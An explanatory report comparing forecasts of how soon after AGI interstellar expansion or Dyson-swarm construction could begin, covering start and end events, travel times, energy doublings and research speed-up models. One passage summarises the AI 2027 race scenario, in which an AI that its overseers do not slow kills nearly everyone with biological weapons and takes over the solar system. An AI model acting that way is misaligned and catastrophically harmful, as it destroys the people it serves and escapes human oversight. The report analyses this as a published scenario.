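# How soon after AGI could interstellar expansion begin?

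## Choosing the start and the end of the interval

Interstellar expansion is the spread of a civilisation, or of machines it has built, from its home star to other stars. Humanity has so far sent only five spacecraft on paths out of the solar system, none of them aimed at a star. Forecasters have taken up the subject because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Enough of these systems might do centuries of research in years, and then run the mines, factories and launchers that interstellar travel would need.

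Published answers to "how soon?" vary widely. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, opens with forecaster Ajeya Cotra's claim that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will likely have near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after starting work. *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks about a different milestone, the construction of a very large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. In November 2025, the question's 46 forecasters put the probability at 0.3%.

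Part of that gap is real disagreement about how fast machines can invent and build. But Cotra timed the invention of a spacecraft, the Metaculus crowd timed work on a megastructure, and they measured from different start events. The interval runs from a stated start event to a stated end event, and changing either can lengthen or shorten it by decades.

### Where the clock starts

The interval usually starts at AGI, though forecasters disagree on how to recognise it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, uses a strict test under which the AI must be on commercial sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert expected most of the Institute's panel to agree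 by 2050 that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, expected that agreement by 2047.

Others think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers using a looser test for AGI, a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that such a system already exists. The poll is small, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also hinted in September 2026 that the firm's GPT-6 Astra model may mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg account that Insider.gr carried in Greek. A launch in 2060 would come 34 years after AGI if Brockman is right, but ten years after if the Institute's median expert is right.

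The interval could also start later, at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work. This is closer to the point from which Cotra counts. Superintelligence might follow AGI within months if AI systems quickly improve their own successors, or it might take much longer. In the Cybernews poll, 5.9% thought it was already here and 12.7% thought it was more than 25 years away. Some writers start earlier than AGI, at the automation of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons to expect that milestone before the automation of most other work: AI research is mainly digital, it has clear measures of success, and AI companies hold unmatched data on their own workflows.

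Full automation is the point at which machines also do essentially all physical work. It may come years after AGI, because even if software can design a robot factory, someone still has to build the factory and the robots. An AGI that can do only cognitive work can design a star probe, but it needs people, or machines that people have already built, to make the parts.

The best-known survey evidence on the length of the lag is odd. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their forecast reached 50% only in 2116. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, published a newer round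 in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the dates in that round are 2042 and 2098, so the gap is now 56 years, down from 69.

Read literally, the two questions describe nearly the same event, since occupations are made up of tasks and both questions include physical work. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the difference. Respondents may have considered physical labour when thinking about occupations but forgotten it when thinking about tasks. They may have considered what employers would adopt instead of what machines could do, although the instructions told them not to. Answering questions about particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, may also have made them more cautious. Wording had a large effect within the task question too. Respondents who named a year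 for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away.

Contrary to the common assumption that desk work will be automated first, these researchers most often named computer and mathematical jobs as likely to be among the last automated. They expected it would take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house and 19 before one could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. Progress in AI research since 2023 makes that order look doubtful, but "AGI first, robots later" is still a hypothesis.

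So the 56-year gap is poor evidence of how long after AGI full automation will arrive. It does show how an unexamined start event can distort a forecast. A launch in 2070 would come 28 years after the 2042 date and 28 years before the 2098 date (own calculation).

### Where the clock stops

The candidates for an end event run roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest.

| End event | The clock stops when |
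|---|---|
| Object leaving the solar system | a human-made object passes a stated boundary of the solar system |
| Probe aimed at another star | a craft departs on a course that will take it to a target star within a stated time |
| Self-replicating probe | a craft departs that can stop at its destination and build copies of itself from material there |
| Dyson swarm under construction | builders start to place collectors around the Sun as part of a planned swarm |
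| Finished Dyson swarm | the collectors capture a stated share of the Sun's light |
| First settled system | an industry around another star sustains itself and grows |
| Settled galaxy | most usable star systems in the Milky Way hold such an industry |

The order is not strict. Some plans build part of a swarm first, to power the launchers, and then the swarm precedes the probe.

Whether Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, satisfies even the easiest row depends on how we define the edge of the solar system. Gohd (2026), in *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*, reported that the craft reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026. It left the heliosphere, the bubble of charged particles that the Sun blows around itself, on 25 August 2012, and space scientists say it has been in interstellar space since then. In everyday speech the solar system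 ends at the last planet, Neptune, which is about 30 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The scientific consensus, as NASA explains, puts the edge at the Oort Cloud, a shell of comets whose outer limit is around 100,000 AU away. By that standard Voyager 1 has not left, since it needs about 300 years to reach the cloud's inner edge and perhaps 30,000 to pass beyond the outer one.

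On the loosest definition, the interval is negative. If AGI arrives in 2042, Voyager 1 will have entered interstellar space thirty years earlier. On the strictest definition, Voyager 1 will not leave the solar system until roughly the year 32,000, even though it needs no further work to get there.

Voyager 1 also doesn't count as a probe to another star, although NASA expects it to come within 1.7 light-years of Gliese 445 in the year 40,272. NASA says the star is moving towards Voyager 1 faster than Voyager 1 is moving towards it. The end event therefore needs to include a target star and a time limit for reaching it, as well as a departure.

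A badly chosen end event can also be harder to reach than it looks. A companion question on Metaculus is whether another spacecraft will have overtaken Voyager 1 as the farthest from Earth five years after AGI, and forecasters put that at 0.8% in November 2025. If AGI arrived in November 2026 and a rival spacecraft left the same day, the rival would have to cover about 190 AU in five years, at an average of some 180 km/s, more than ten times Voyager 1's speed (own calculation). A probe that left at the end of year four at twice that speed would be less than halfway to Voyager 1 at the five-year mark, so it would not count. Neither would a finished launcher with a craft on the pad. The 0.8% is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone will be able to send a probe to a star by then.

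The self-replicating probe is the end event that matters most for expansion, because one success can lead to many. Epoch AI defines it as a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch those copies onward at a large fraction of light speed. The launch requirement is demanding because the probe has to reproduce its launch system as well as itself. A machine that settles only one system would meet the definition in the table but not Epoch AI's.

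For Dyson swarms, the word "building" is ambiguous. Traders on the prediction market *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* had to argue over the question before they could price it. One asked whether "capable" meant drawing up plans or also commanding enough industry to carry them out. The answer was that it included the industry. Someone else then asked how anyone would test for that, and one proposal was to rewrite the question around the start of "serious construction". The dates implied by these three readings could easily be decades apart.

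### Distances and energies

The nearest star to the Sun is Proxima Centauri, in the Alpha Centauri system, at 4.24 light-years. The table gives travel times at constant speed, excluding acceleration and braking (own calculation). Tau Ceti is a nearby Sun-like star, and reaching the far edge of the Milky Way represents settling the galaxy.

| Destination | Distance (light-years) | At Voyager 1's 17.1 km/s | At 1% of light speed | At 10% | At 50% |
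|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.24 | 74,000 years | 424 years | 42 years | 8.5 years |
| Tau Ceti | 11.9 | 209,000 years | 1,190 years | 119 years | 24 years |
| Far edge of the Milky Way | about 75,000 | 1.3 billion years | 7.5 million years | 750,000 years | 150,000 years |

The Voyager column is consistent with Centauri Dreams' *Voyager to a Star* (2015), which gives a travel time of more than 70,000 years to another star at that speed.

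For any end event that involves arrival, travel time matters far more than research time. If AI cut the development of a probe from thirty years to three, it would save 27 years, while raising the cruising speed from 1% to 10% of light speed would save 382 years on the way to Proxima. News of the arrival would then take another 4.24 years to come back. Settling the galaxy would take at least 75,000 years whatever anyone invents, unless known physics is wrong about the speed of light. Forecasts in years after AGI can therefore only cover launches, swarms and, at best, the closest few stars.

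Energy sets the scale for swarms. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, so a complete swarm would command some 19 trillion times as much power as the world uses today. A quantity grows that much in about 44 doublings:

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44

The climb takes 44 doublings, which is 44 years at one doubling a year, under four years at one a month, and about 1,500 years at 2% annual growth. The definition of "finished" matters less than one might expect, since a swarm that captures only a millionth of the sunlight still needs 24 doublings (all own calculations). Metaculus forecasters expected humanity to use 422,000 terawatt-hours five years after AGI. If that is an annual figure, it comes to about 48 terawatts, a little over one doubling.

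### What could happen and what will

Forecasts of this kind often conflate three questions: whether physics permits something, whether someone could do it by a given date with full effort (ample money, top priority and no one blocking it), and whether anyone will actually do it by then.

Exploratory engineering, which works out from known physics whether and how a future technology could be built, mostly shows what is physically possible. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as a success. In 1903 he calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds that space travel needs, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later, in 1944. Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communication satellites by about 19 years. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked these cases because they worked, and says that such analysis is better at showing a plausible route than at giving a date.

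Feasibility at full effort also requires a workforce, a stock of machines and a schedule. It depends on the minimum launch capability, which is the least technology, energy and industry with which someone can send a given probe. Grace and colleagues used a similar idea in their survey of AI tasks. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

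The Metaculus questions are about what will happen, which depends on choice as well as feasibility. The probability that someone has done a thing by a date is the probability that it is feasible by then, multiplied by the probability that someone does it if it is feasible. A 0.3% chance of a swarm under construction could mean that the forecasters think a swarm is almost certainly infeasible within five years. It could equally mean that they give it a 30% chance of being feasible and, in that case, a 1% chance of anyone starting one so soon. The 0.3% figure is consistent with both views, which imply very different things about what AGI could do.

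Voyager 1 illustrates the difference between what could happen and what will. Nearly half a century after its launch, no craft is leaving the Sun faster. Physics permits a faster one, and space agencies could probably have sent one with enough money and patience, but they spent the money on other things.

### A checklist for reading a forecast

Cotra's sentence about near-light-speed spacecraft serves as the worked example.

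1. **Start event.** What starts the clock, and how would anyone know that it had happened? Cotra starts with a vast population of superhuman agents, which is later than AGI on most definitions.
2. **End event.** Is it an invention, a launch, an arrival or a finished structure? Hers is an invention, so her year or two includes no voyage and not necessarily a launch.
3. **Kind of claim.** Is it about what is possible, what is feasible at full effort, or what is likely? She says "will likely", about development. Whether anyone would then send the craft is a separate matter.
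4. **Assumptions about the AI.** How many systems are there, how fast do they work, and what machines do they control? Epoch AI wants forecasters to state all of this before they estimate anything. The quoted sentence gives no figures.
5. **Steps on the clock.** Does the estimate cover research alone, or also factories, test flights and permission to launch?
6. **Probability.** Is the date a median, a best guess or an early possibility, and does it assume that AGI arrives by a certain year?

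## Published forecasts compared on one clock

AGI is the fairest common starting point, because most published forecasts of space expansion start there or at an event that can be related to it. A common end point is harder to find, because none of the forecasters below who count from AGI dates an interstellar launch, the natural choice. The closest substitute is the start of work on a Dyson swarm, which most of them come near to dating.

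### The fast forecasts

Cotra's forecast of a year or two is the shortest. In the passage that Epoch AI quotes, she mentions near-light-speed spacecraft only as an example, alongside molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things with molecular precision), so her forecast could come true without any spacecraft.

Cotra counts from the arrival of superhuman agents, so counting from AGI requires adding the time between the two, and estimates of that time differ by a factor of fourteen. In July 2026, 357 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 28 months from "weak" AGI, a lower bar than AGI as usually defined, to the first superintelligence. Their forecasts ranged from about eight months to almost ten years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, allows two months in one of its two endings. Added to Cotra's one to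 two years, the two-month estimate puts the spacecraft 14 to 26 months after AGI, and the Metaculus median puts them 40 to 52 months after, or roughly three to four years (own calculation).

Cotra was more guarded in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. She thinks that in the early 2030s AI will probably beat the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. Such AI could direct human workers to build robots for it. Maybe a year or a couple of years later, AIs and robots might run the whole chain that makes more of them, from raw materials to chip factories. She has "pretty wide uncertainty" about how hard this will be. She sees a pretty good chance that the world in 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. Her forecast leaves nearly twenty years for that change, compared with one or two in the sentence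 about spacecraft.

*AI 2027* has the most detail about space. Its story forks in late 2027, when a fictional American AI company's oversight committee decides whether to slow down and make its systems safer.

If the company keeps racing, AI surpasses all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. The US and China waive bureaucratic rules in special economic zones, where factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. By late 2029 these zones are full, and new ones around the world are speeding up manufacturing for space exploration. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Its robots spread through the solar system, and by 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun.

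In the slowdown ending, the company's AI surpasses the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task in February 2028, and superintelligence follows in April. Rockets start launching around 2030. People settle the solar system and "prepare to go beyond", which is the closest either ending comes to describing an interstellar departure. The race ending gives the distance to Alpha Centauri but no departure date.

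Kokotajlo and colleagues have expansion into space begin around 2030 whether or not humans survive. In their slowdown ending, people still have governments and need to set up a US–China treaty and a new world government, but the forecast adds no delay to the first launches for this. The two superintelligences divide the resources of space between themselves in July 2028, before the rockets needed to collect them exist.

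The rings of 2035 would be a swarm under construction and very far from finished. Suppose "trillions of tons" means three trillion, all of it made into collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. They would intercept about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts, which is some 200,000 times what humanity uses now and about a hundred-millionth of the Sun's output. Reaching that level from today's energy use takes between 17 and 18 doublings, or one every five months or so for seven years (all own calculations). The forecast's estimate for the end of 2028 is that a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year. The 2035 date works only if later doublings come much faster, or if the satellites are heavier than assumed here or mostly do something other than collect energy.

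Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They say that much of it is guesswork and that their forecast is much better grounded up to 2026 than after it. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. They also gave one year to the stage in which AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone, but thought it could go five times faster or slower. This uncertainty falls mostly before AGI, so it shifts the calendar dates but not the interval between AGI and interstellar expansion. They give no comparable range for the years in space, where one would expect it to be wider.

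### What the crowds expect

The Metaculus question by will_aldred needs no conversion. In December 2024, its 37 forecasters put the probability at 1%, with a displayed range from 0.1% to 10%. By November 2025, with nine more forecasters, the probability had fallen to 0.3%. With so few people and such small probabilities, a handful of newcomers could account for the fall, so it's poor evidence that anyone learned something about swarms that year. The hundredfold range is more informative, because it shows how widely estimates varied even among people who chose to answer this question.

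Metaculus has scheduled the question to end on 1 January 2036. That leaves five years after AGI only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. If AGI arrives later, Metaculus would have to extend the question.

The race ending of *AI 2027* would almost certainly count as a yes, so someone who puts the chance of a swarm under construction at 0.3% cannot give that ending, or anything like it, more than a 0.3% chance once AGI exists. That is a very confident rejection. But Metaculus forecasters compete for scores, which nobody can collect if AI has killed everyone, so the crowd may give such worlds too little weight.

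Traders on play-money prediction markets have forecast a more distant event. For *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?*, a structure counts only if it captures at least 1% of the Sun's output and at least three independent space agencies confirm it. In December 2025 the traders gave a 4% chance to a date before 2050, 21% to the second half of this century, 16% to the next century and 59% to "never".

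The 59% for "never" is better read as 59% for "not before 2200, if at all", because the last dated answer covers 2150 to 2199 and a trader who expects a swarm in 2500 can only choose "never". The rules count a swarm built by rogue AI, but it is hard to imagine three independent space agencies certifying one after the events of the race ending.

These prices are also noisy. *Will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere before 2100?* uses the same 1% threshold and the same three agencies, and in April 2025 its traders put the probability at 11%. The dated answers in the December market add up to 25% for the same event. Neither market had attracted much play money, and traders alive today have little reason to correct a wrong price on a bet that pays out in 2100 or 2200.

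### The forecasts side by side

The market rows assume AGI in 2050, the date the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave. The last row comes from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who calculated in 2013 that gathering the material for a swarm would take about 31 years. The conversions are this report's own calculations.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Stated interval | Counted from AGI | Kind |
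|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI (2026) | vast population of superhuman agents at work | someone has developed near-light-speed craft | 1–2 years | 1–4 years | intuition, backed by an argument about research speed |
| Cotra, interviewed by 80,000 Hours | AI beats experts at all remote work | AIs and robots make more of themselves unaided | 1–2 years | 1–2 years, to full automation only | intuition |
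| Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), race ending | end of 2027 | rings of satellites orbit the Sun, by 2035 | about 7 years | work on a swarm starts within 7 years | scenario |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), slowdown ending | February 2028 | people start to settle the solar system, about 2030 | about 2 years | about 2 years, with no swarm | scenario |
| will_aldred (November 2025) | AGI | swarm under construction | 0.3% within 5 years | 0.3% within 5 years | crowd forecast |
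| *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* (December 2025) | none, calendar dates | swarm captures 1% of sunlight | 25% before 2100, 41% before 2200 | 25% within 50 years, 41% within 150 | play-money crowd |
| *Will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere before 2100?* (April 2025) | none, calendar dates | swarm captures 1% of sunlight | 11% before 2100 | 11% within 50 years | play-money crowd |
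| Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) | mining begins | material for a full swarm gathered | 31 years | 31 years, plus the wait before mining begins | calculation |

Only one row is a calculation, and AI plays no part in it.

### How much of the gap is definition

Cotra's year or two and the Metaculus crowd's 0.3% are closer together when both are measured from AGI. If superintelligence arrives when the crowd's median forecast expects it, her spacecraft appear 40 to 52 months after AGI, which leaves 8 to 20 months of the five-year window for someone to start on a swarm (own calculation). A forecaster at the slow end of that crowd expects superintelligence almost ten years after weak AGI. This person could agree with everything Cotra says about superhuman agents and still answer "almost certainly not" to the swarm question, because the agents would probably arrive after the five years were up.

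Conflicting definitions of AGI also make forecasts harder to compare. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of the ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030, but eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked how both could be true, some of them fell back on the view that we more or less have AGI already. For them, "five years after AGI" might mean a date around now, and predicting that there will be no Dyson swarm by then requires no theory of industrial growth.

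Different definitions don't fully explain the gap, though. If superintelligence takes the median 28 months and Cotra is right about what follows, a civilisation will have had near-light-speed spacecraft for at least eight months by the end of the five-year window. Accepting the 0.3% figure would then mean believing that such a civilisation would almost never have begun putting collectors around its star. Some forecasters may believe this, since a civilisation able to build a swarm may not want one. Most of the crowd probably just doesn't expect the spacecraft to exist by then.

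The underlying disagreement is about economic growth. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said thoughtful people's forecasts range from AI adding about 0.3 percentage points to growth to a peak growth rate of 1,000% a year or more. If energy use grew in step with the economy, a swarm that captures 1% of the Sun's output would take about 1,140 years at 2.3% a year and about 11 years at 1,000% (own calculation). That hundredfold difference covers most of the gap between forecasts of "soon after AGI" and "centuries, if ever", and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines a swarm.

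The sceptics in Cotra's account seldom argue about space. They start from the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew at about 2% a year as electricity, radio, television and computers arrived. None of these inventions caused a visible jump in the growth rate, though people predicted a boom each time. The sceptics expect AI to be the next invention that keeps growth at 2%, and they think any story in which everything happens quickly leaves out unforeseen delays.

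The fast camp looks further back, to around 3000 BC, when growth may have been 0.1% a year, which would mean the rate has risen at least tenfold since. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Once AIs and robots can do all the work of making more AIs and robots, a similar loop could run without waiting for children to grow up. Sceptics say estimates of ancient growth are too uncertain to rely on, but accept that the Industrial Revolution greatly raised the rate.

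Cotra says that she leans towards the fast side and may not give a balanced account. She thinks neither camp moves because each can already explain the other's mistake. Sceptics think the fast camp always expects a revolution and is always wrong, while the fast camp thinks sceptics assume that some bottleneck will turn up. Her strongest point is that the bottlenecks sceptics name might well rule out growth of 1,000% a year, but it doesn't follow that growth must stop at 2%, or even at 10%. If she is right, the intermediate outcomes deserve more attention than either camp gives them. Epoch AI notes that people often argue advanced AI could push growth above 30% a year. At 30%, the same 1% swarm would take about a century (own calculation).

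### The estimate that hardly anyone makes

Epoch AI's complaint in July 2026 was that this whole debate covers only half of the question. As its essay breaks the argument down, the claim that AI will soon produce Dyson swarms and starships has two parts. One is that automating AI research makes AI very much better very quickly, which the writers find quite plausible. The other is that enough of these systems could then build the technologies in a couple of years. That depends on how hard the technologies are to develop, and almost nobody has tried to work it out. (Epoch AI attaches a notice that such posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.)

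No row in the table gives an estimate of how much research a near-light-speed spacecraft needs, in experiments, researcher-years or anything else. Cotra based her number on a view of how fast superhuman agents would invent things in general. Armstrong and Sandberg took the engineering seriously, starting from a 1980s probe design and a procedure for dismantling planets, but their estimate is for a construction project with no AI workforce.

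Forecasters often use economic growth as a proxy for progress toward interstellar expansion, as the calculation of 11 and 1,140 years above does. Epoch AI warns against relying on it, because a hundredfold increase in world output would not show whether anyone had set out for another star. Real GDP growth could even fall during full automation while production, in the ordinary sense, grew explosively. Others point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, as evidence that physical things can multiply quickly, but nobody knows whether factories are similar enough to flies to do the same.

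Epoch AI wants something narrower. It wants forecasters to state their assumptions about the AI, define one technology concretely, estimate how long the AI would need to develop it or what resources it would use, and then vary the assumptions. For example, they could estimate how much sooner the technology would arrive with a large number of AIs that match human ability and speed, and then with the same AIs working a hundred times faster. Epoch AI's writers could name only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar-power industry run by robots, which he finds could double in size within weeks.

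Epoch AI argues that forecasters can set an upper limit on how long a superintelligence would take to develop a technology without modeling the superintelligence itself. They can instead estimate how long a billion AIs would take if each were as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If those AIs could do it within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they would need sixty years, a superintelligence might still find a shorter way, so the estimate would show only that a faster forecast depends on abilities beyond those of the best human experts. Nobody in the table has made such an estimate for Cotra's spacecraft, so it is unclear whether her forecast of a year or two requires minds far better than ours or only a very large number of minds as good as ours.

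## Estimating how far AI would compress the research

To estimate how long AI would take to design Cotra's spacecraft, forecasters need to know how many years the remaining research would take human researchers at today's pace, and how much faster AI would do it. Most published work concerns the speed-up, and the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse make one of the fullest arguments that it would be large.

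### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will more likely than not drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. That decade begins soon after parity, when AI systems together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. Parity should come at about the same time as AGI or soon after, once enough copies are running.

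Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold and the computing power available for running models rises about 2.5-fold. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while its contribution is small, but once it matches the human contribution, the total grows at something like AI's own rate.

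MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't require AI research effort to keep growing 25-fold a year. In their conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from getting larger, AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own software, and growth in hardware and efficiency slows by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive case, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, or a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

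Extra effort buys less and less progress, however. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and they find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse capture both effects with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The values λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 come from estimates for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. With this λ, a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. The β term slows research further as technology advances.

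Immediately raising the pace of progress tenfold takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the research effort. Keeping up that pace as ideas get harder to find takes 40% more effort each year, which compounds to another 29-fold increase over ten years. Fitting a century of progress into a decade therefore requires research effort to grow about 620-fold. In the conservative case it grows ten-million-fold, which by their calculation is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old pace.

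Research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical work, so MacAskill and Moorhouse split S into thinking, with an exponent of 0.7, and physical inputs, with an exponent of 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If the physical inputs didn't grow at all, thinking would have to grow about 9,800-fold instead of 620-fold (own calculation). That is close to the 10,000-fold increase they adopt as a cautious requirement, which the conservative case still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

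But 70% is an average across all research, and a programme to build space hardware may depend more on equipment than most. If the exponent on thinking were below about 0.4, the conservative case would no longer fit a century of research into a decade (own calculation).

In their footnotes, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a more serious difficulty, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose extra researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel, until all that remains is waiting for experiments that must be done in sequence. The growth rate then rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

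The conservative case is weaker than a 13-fold speedup suggests, because progress reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, progress over the ten years averages about seven times the old pace, which gives 70 years of progress (own calculation). So if enough of the work has to happen in sequence, the conservative case gives less than a century of progress in the decade.

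### From average progress to one machine

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the worry about experiments partly by noting that overall progress is an average. The world could still get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. That is a fair defence of their claim, but it doesn't help forecast a probe, which can't fly until every part is ready.

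Forecasters need an estimate for the machine itself, and Epoch AI's procedure for making one has three steps:

1. **Define the technology.** Epoch AI's example is the self-replicating probe. "Interstellar technology" would be too vague to cost.
2. **Fix the assumptions about AI.** One could assume, for instance, that each AI can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Ten million such chips would then match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in number. The forecaster also has to say how fast the AIs think and what physical equipment they control.
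3. **Estimate the time or the resources.** This is where exploratory engineering comes in, because someone has to work out what the machine consists of before anyone can count the work left to do.

Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation shows how much pure reasoning can settle. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket must start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it ends up. With gunpowder, at perhaps 1 km/s, the ratio is about 12,000 (own calculation), which rules gunpowder out without anyone having to build the rocket. Clarke similarly worked out that three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator, could relay radio, television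 and telephone signals almost everywhere.

Successes picked after the fact don't show how often such reasoning fails, but these two show what it leaves out. Tsiolkovsky had done the kind of work that AI should be best at speeding up, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. Some of those years were spent testing engines, and others passed because few people had the money or interest to build any. To estimate how much AI would have shortened the 41 years, we would need to know how much of the delay came from each.

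### Thinking time and waiting time

A simple formula makes that division explicit. Let T0 be the number of years that human researchers would need at today's pace, and let s be the share of that time that goes on physical experiments. If AI makes the thinking a times faster and the experiments b times faster, the programme takes

T = T0 × [(1 − s)/a + s/b]

Computer scientists call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

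Suppose the programme would take humans a century, experiments take up 20% of that time, and AI makes thinking a hundred times faster and experiments twice as fast. Then T = 100 × (0.008 + 0.1) = 10.8 years, with thinking taking under ten months and experiments ten years. Making the AI think another ten times faster would save about nine months, while doubling the speed of the experiments again would save five years.

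The table keeps T0 at 100 years and a at 100, and gives the length of the programme in years (own calculation).

| Share of the programme that is experiments | Experiments no faster | Twice as fast | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 25.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

A hundredfold speed-up in thinking is a reasonable assumption once AGI exists. If λ is 0.75, it requires about 460 times the research effort, a level reached within four years of parity in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case (own calculation). A programme that can draw AIs away from other work would reach that level sooner.

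By the same formula, if the spacecraft needs a century of research and experiments make up 20% of it, experiments would have to run about 17 times faster to finish in two years, the upper end of Cotra's forecast, and a hundred times faster to finish in one. But if the spacecraft is only twenty years of ordinary research away, the programme takes 2.2 years even with experiments at twice today's speed (own calculation). Her forecast could therefore be right either because AI speeds up research enormously or because the spacecraft is easier to develop than it looks.

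The formula assumes that all experiments speed up equally, but in real programmes they don't. A programme can't finish faster than its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If one indispensable test takes 15 years and nobody can shorten it, the programme takes at least 15 years, however fast the other experiments are.

### Experiments that resist compression

At least four kinds of experiment could end up on the critical path of an interstellar probe.

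Engineers need to know how materials age. A craft travelling to Proxima Centauri at 10% of light speed would take 42 years, and its seals, wiring and chips must still work when it arrives. Heating samples of these parts can shorten the tests. As a rule of thumb, chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C, so a sample kept 40°C hotter would go through 42 years of ageing in about 2.6 years (own calculation). This works only if heat speeds up the same process that would destroy the part in flight. Hot samples can fail in ways that cold ones never would, and radiation causes a different kind of damage. Testing the life of a whole probe is harder still.

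Closed self-replication means that a machine makes all its own parts, including the chips, from raw material. To test this, engineers have to let the machine build a copy and the copy build another, since small faults may accumulate from one generation to the next. Each generation has to wait for the one before it, so five generations take two and a half years at six months each, but only a few months if a generation takes weeks, as Binder's design for a robot-run solar industry suggests it might. The length of the test therefore depends on how fast factories can grow.

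Tests in interstellar space can't begin until a craft gets there. Voyager 1 took 35 years. At 10% of light speed the trip would take about a week (own calculation), but that speed requires a launcher that has yet to be built. Until it exists, engineers can fire dust grains at samples in a laboratory, though this tests little besides the shield.

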